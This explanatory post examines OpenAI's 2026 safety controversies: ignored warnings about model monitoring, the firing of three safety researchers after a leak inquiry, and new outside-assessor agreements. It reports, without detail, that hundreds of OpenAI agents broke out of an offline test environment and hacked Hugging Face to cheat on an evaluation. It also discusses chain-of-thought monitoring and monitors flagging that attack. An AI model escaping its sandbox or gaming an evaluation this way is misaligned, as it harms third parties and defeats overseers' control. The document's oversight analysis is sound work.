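DT Next also ran the Times article in India, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Reporters saw the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

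In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents did it to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

The Times' description doesn't make clear whether the employees foresaw a breakout or just wanted closer supervision, but they were probably right that monitoring was a weak point. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said on 29 October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours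 ahead. That figure may be optimistic, because an attack is easier to catch in a replay, when the engineers already know what happened.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

Nobody has said publicly whether the warning reached the SSC. The Times described emails to executives, and staff told its reporters that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions. The two employees may also have written to a director or used the Integrity Line, or an executive may have told the committee, but there is no public evidence of any of this.

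The SSC was the obvious body to settle the dispute, because executives pressed on to keep to the release schedule and the committee can delay a release. If its members heard of the emails, they share responsibility for letting the tests continue. Otherwise, executives alone decided that the schedule mattered more than the employees' concern. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) assumed that the directors would do nothing even after the news came out, and argued that they should then be liable.

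Before the Times story, Texas congressman Greg Casar had written to OpenAI on 10 August to ask about reports that it tested models on a separate system that was unmonitored by default (Greg Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar's office released a second letter, in which he called OpenAI's unwillingness to provide the information he had requested "deeply concerning". According to Constantin, lawmakers later complained that the August reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

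California's lawsuit may reveal more, because the state could demand the emails and any board papers that mention them if the case goes far enough. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes and counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### The researchers' contacts outside OpenAI

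Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on keeping AI systems under human control. Much of that work concerned the "chain of thought", the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. People or other models can read this text to catch a plan to cheat or cause harm. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a paper, co-written with Wang, that urged developers to preserve this form of monitoring.

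The most detailed account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Such models might be more capable but harder to monitor. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

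By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to the Redwood scientist about it, and that he then sent the scientist a version without company secrets.

Korbak dealt with the same scientist because of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had agreed to the investigation, but people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR then contracted the Redwood scientist to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack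 and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

By late summer, then, two of the three researchers were in contact with the same outsider, at least partly with OpenAI's approval.

### The leak inquiry

The events that led to the dismissals took about a month:

1. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
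2. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.
3. OpenAI's security investigators questioned several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named the Redwood scientist as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal chats with him.
4. The investigators saw that some of the three had set messages in those chats to disappear.
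5. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

The Redwood scientist denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. The three researchers also deny being the source. They believe the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to designs that can't be monitored.

OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

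### The reasons OpenAI gave

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them appear in posts on X, in interviews and in a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
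| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked | He never shared company secrets, and he checked with his managers before sharing material |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Wang said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier. According to the joint letter, she couldn't remove it herself, and her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own.

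OpenAI has said less about each person. On 1 October it said the researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". It told NPR they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

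A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. It is unclear from this what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong once she had access.

OpenAI has consistently denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and a research leader repeated the denial in a memo to staff on 7 October. Two days later, the company said on X that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

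### Leak inquiry or pretext

OpenAI's explanation is more plausible than many outsiders allowed. A leak about the design of an important model had been published, and such secrets are valuable. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. The investigators also questioned people other than the three. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check later what someone sent, although Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

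OpenAI had also tolerated some blunt criticism. The blogger Zvi collected posts in which Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI wanted to punish people simply for criticizing it in public, it could have done so earlier, and it did not have to choose Korbak to work with METR.

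The argument that the leak inquiry was a pretext rests partly on who lost their jobs. All three were prominent advocates of outside scrutiny or of limits on OpenAI's future models, and two had just worked on the investigation of the company's worst known incident. But a real leak inquiry could have produced the same result. The employees who push hardest for outside oversight also talk to outsiders the most, so investigators searching for unauthorised contacts would find them first.

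OpenAI's silence towards the researchers is harder to explain. It has good reasons not to publish personnel files, and a detailed public statement might reveal the secret it was trying to protect, but it could still tell Balesni privately which document he wrongly shared. He publicly invited OpenAI to write to him with specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't. If the policies were as clear as OpenAI claims, it should be able to say which rule he broke and when. Its lawyers may have advised it not to put anything in writing that the researchers could use in a lawsuit.

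The allegation against Wang also fits poorly with the leak, because nobody has publicly connected the executive's email to The Information's story. If her account is right, OpenAI punished her for an IT failure she had reported. OpenAI says the cases involved more than the researchers' statements mention, but it has not said what.

The motives may also have been mixed. Managers who already found the three difficult might have read ambiguous evidence harshly without consciously looking for an excuse. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

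On the public evidence, it seems somewhat more likely that OpenAI was genuinely investigating leaks and came to treat contact with safety organisations as suspicious than that it planned to remove critics. That judgement could easily change with the investigators' findings, the rules given to staff who worked with METR, Wang's requests to the IT department, or a comparison with other employees who used Signal for work. If dozens of others used Signal for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain what else the three had done.

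Former employees have been less charitable, partly because of earlier cases such as Aschenbrenner's. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive earlier in 2026 who had opposed erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

### When a warning is also a disclosure

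OpenAI's policy protects employees who raise safety concerns but treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct, so a single conversation with an outside evaluator can be both a protected concern and misconduct.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher is helping METR investigate another escape. She notices that the company has given METR logs from only half of the agents. She messages METR's analyst on Signal, tells him to ask for the remaining logs, and explains which internal system recorded them.

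She has raised a safety concern, since METR might otherwise publish a false account of what the agents did. She has also used an app that OpenAI has not approved to tell a third party about an internal system. Her managers may have allowed her to discuss the logs but not the system, or to discuss both but only on Slack. The policy has no rule for how to treat someone who raised a legitimate concern in an unauthorised way.

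Disappearing messages would protect METR's analyst if somebody stole his phone, but they would make her position worse by deleting the evidence that she revealed nothing secret. If OpenAI later suspected her of leaking, it would have only her word for what she had written.

California law wouldn't help her much, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. She would be safer if she first told her manager or Compliance in writing that the logs were incomplete. But if her manager had withheld them, METR might finish its report before anyone answered her.

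Korbak's situation may have resembled this one. According to the joint letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". If so, the company judged conduct from August by rules that may not have been settled until later. OpenAI insists that its policies were clear, which contradicts this account, and the public can't check its claim without seeing them.

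### The letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council

Korbak and colleagues addressed their four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They must have sent it by 7 October, because the research leader responded to it in a memo that day. They published it on 8 October.

It is unclear what the Mission Advisory Council is. The three wrote that all the recipients "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but did not say who sits on the council, whether any of its members are directors or what it can decide. Press reports described the recipients as the board, the safety committees or OpenAI's "safety leadership".

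The three made three recommendations:

- **Outside auditors.** OpenAI should keep the promise that Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The three feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict it.
- **Monitorability.** OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that make their most advanced models harder to monitor, as long as they rely on monitoring for safety.
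- **Open discussion.** OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. It should also set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

The research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with all of this. Zvi pointed out that the company would have expressed support for the proposals whether or not it meant to carry them out. Wang responded, "Let's see how that pans out."

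The second recommendation would require the biggest sacrifice, because a company that gave up a more capable design could lose ground to a competitor that didn't. Balesni therefore wanted an agreement across the industry. OpenAI's research leaders also said that preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". They may have been sincerely describing the problem or justifying waiting for other companies to act.

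The three did not ask the recipients for their jobs back or for a review of the investigation. They may have thought such requests would look self-interested and distract from the recommendations. But the SSC was well placed to carry out a review. Its members could have read the investigators' file in confidence, questioned both sides and told staff whether OpenAI had applied its rules fairly. One member, Paul Christiano, had the technical knowledge to judge whether the material Balesni shared revealed anything important.

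### What directors knew

According to the letter, Balesni worked on the cross-company proposal "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". He understood that senior people supported the work. The Journal mentions only one board member and one senior executive. Neither account names any board member or specifies which of OpenAI's boards was involved.

If this is right, a director discussed Balesni's idea with him before there was any dispute, an advantage Aschenbrenner apparently lacked, but Balesni still lost his job. The director could have supported the proposal's aim without knowing which outsiders would see it or approving a particular message to any of them. OpenAI could accept everything Balesni says about the director and still accuse Balesni of mishandling information. The director could clear up part of this by confirming what he or she knew, but has not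 done so publicly.

The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". The three said nobody had raised this with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. They did not explain what the memo was. It could have been a confidential paper for directors that somebody passed to an outsider, which would be a serious breach, or a version of Balesni's own proposal, which a director had seen and which Balesni says he shared without the secrets. It might also be connected to the email that Wang opened. These are guesses, and OpenAI has not confirmed that such a memo exists.

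The rumour may still have done harm, because employees who hear that colleagues lost their jobs over a memo to the board can't tell whether the offence was leaking it or writing it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but any employees who are afraid have a reason not to confirm his account.

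### Petitions and anonymous interviews

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the U.S. government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Wang, who coined this use of "pacing", guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories.

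The 394 signatories had some protection in their numbers, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss them all for one opinion. But they asked the government to act and didn't threaten to leave, so they put much less pressure on the directors than the staff who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 had. By the time Altman endorsed pacing in September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning and Anthropic's chief executive had endorsed the idea, so it's difficult to say how much the petition influenced Altman.

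In November, Axios reported warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The sources may have raised these concerns with their companies' boards, but there is no public sign that they did.

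### The House letter and the rules for outside assessors

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on work with its most capable models until there was independent oversight. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

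Among other things, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Precise answers would let outsiders test OpenAI's claim that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But a letter from individual members of Congress doesn't compel a reply, and the company could refuse to discuss personnel matters.

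By late November, there appeared to be no public reply to the lawmakers' letter, though OpenAI may have replied privately. There also appeared to be no public response from the SSC to the three researchers, and no public record of a lawsuit by them.

OpenAI acted on the researchers' first recommendation. On 16 November it signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. So OpenAI had not used the researchers' dismissal to end its work with METR, as they had feared, but their fear of narrower access had partly come true. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

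The agreements also set new rules for talking with staff. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

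These rules protect trade secrets, stop assessors from publishing gossip as fact, and make it clearer to employees whom they may talk to, which Korbak and his colleagues had asked for. But they also make the assessors nearly useless as a confidential channel. An employee who isn't on the list and thinks her managers are hiding a failed test can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI finding out that she wants to talk. Wang had worried about such employees in October, when she wrote that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".
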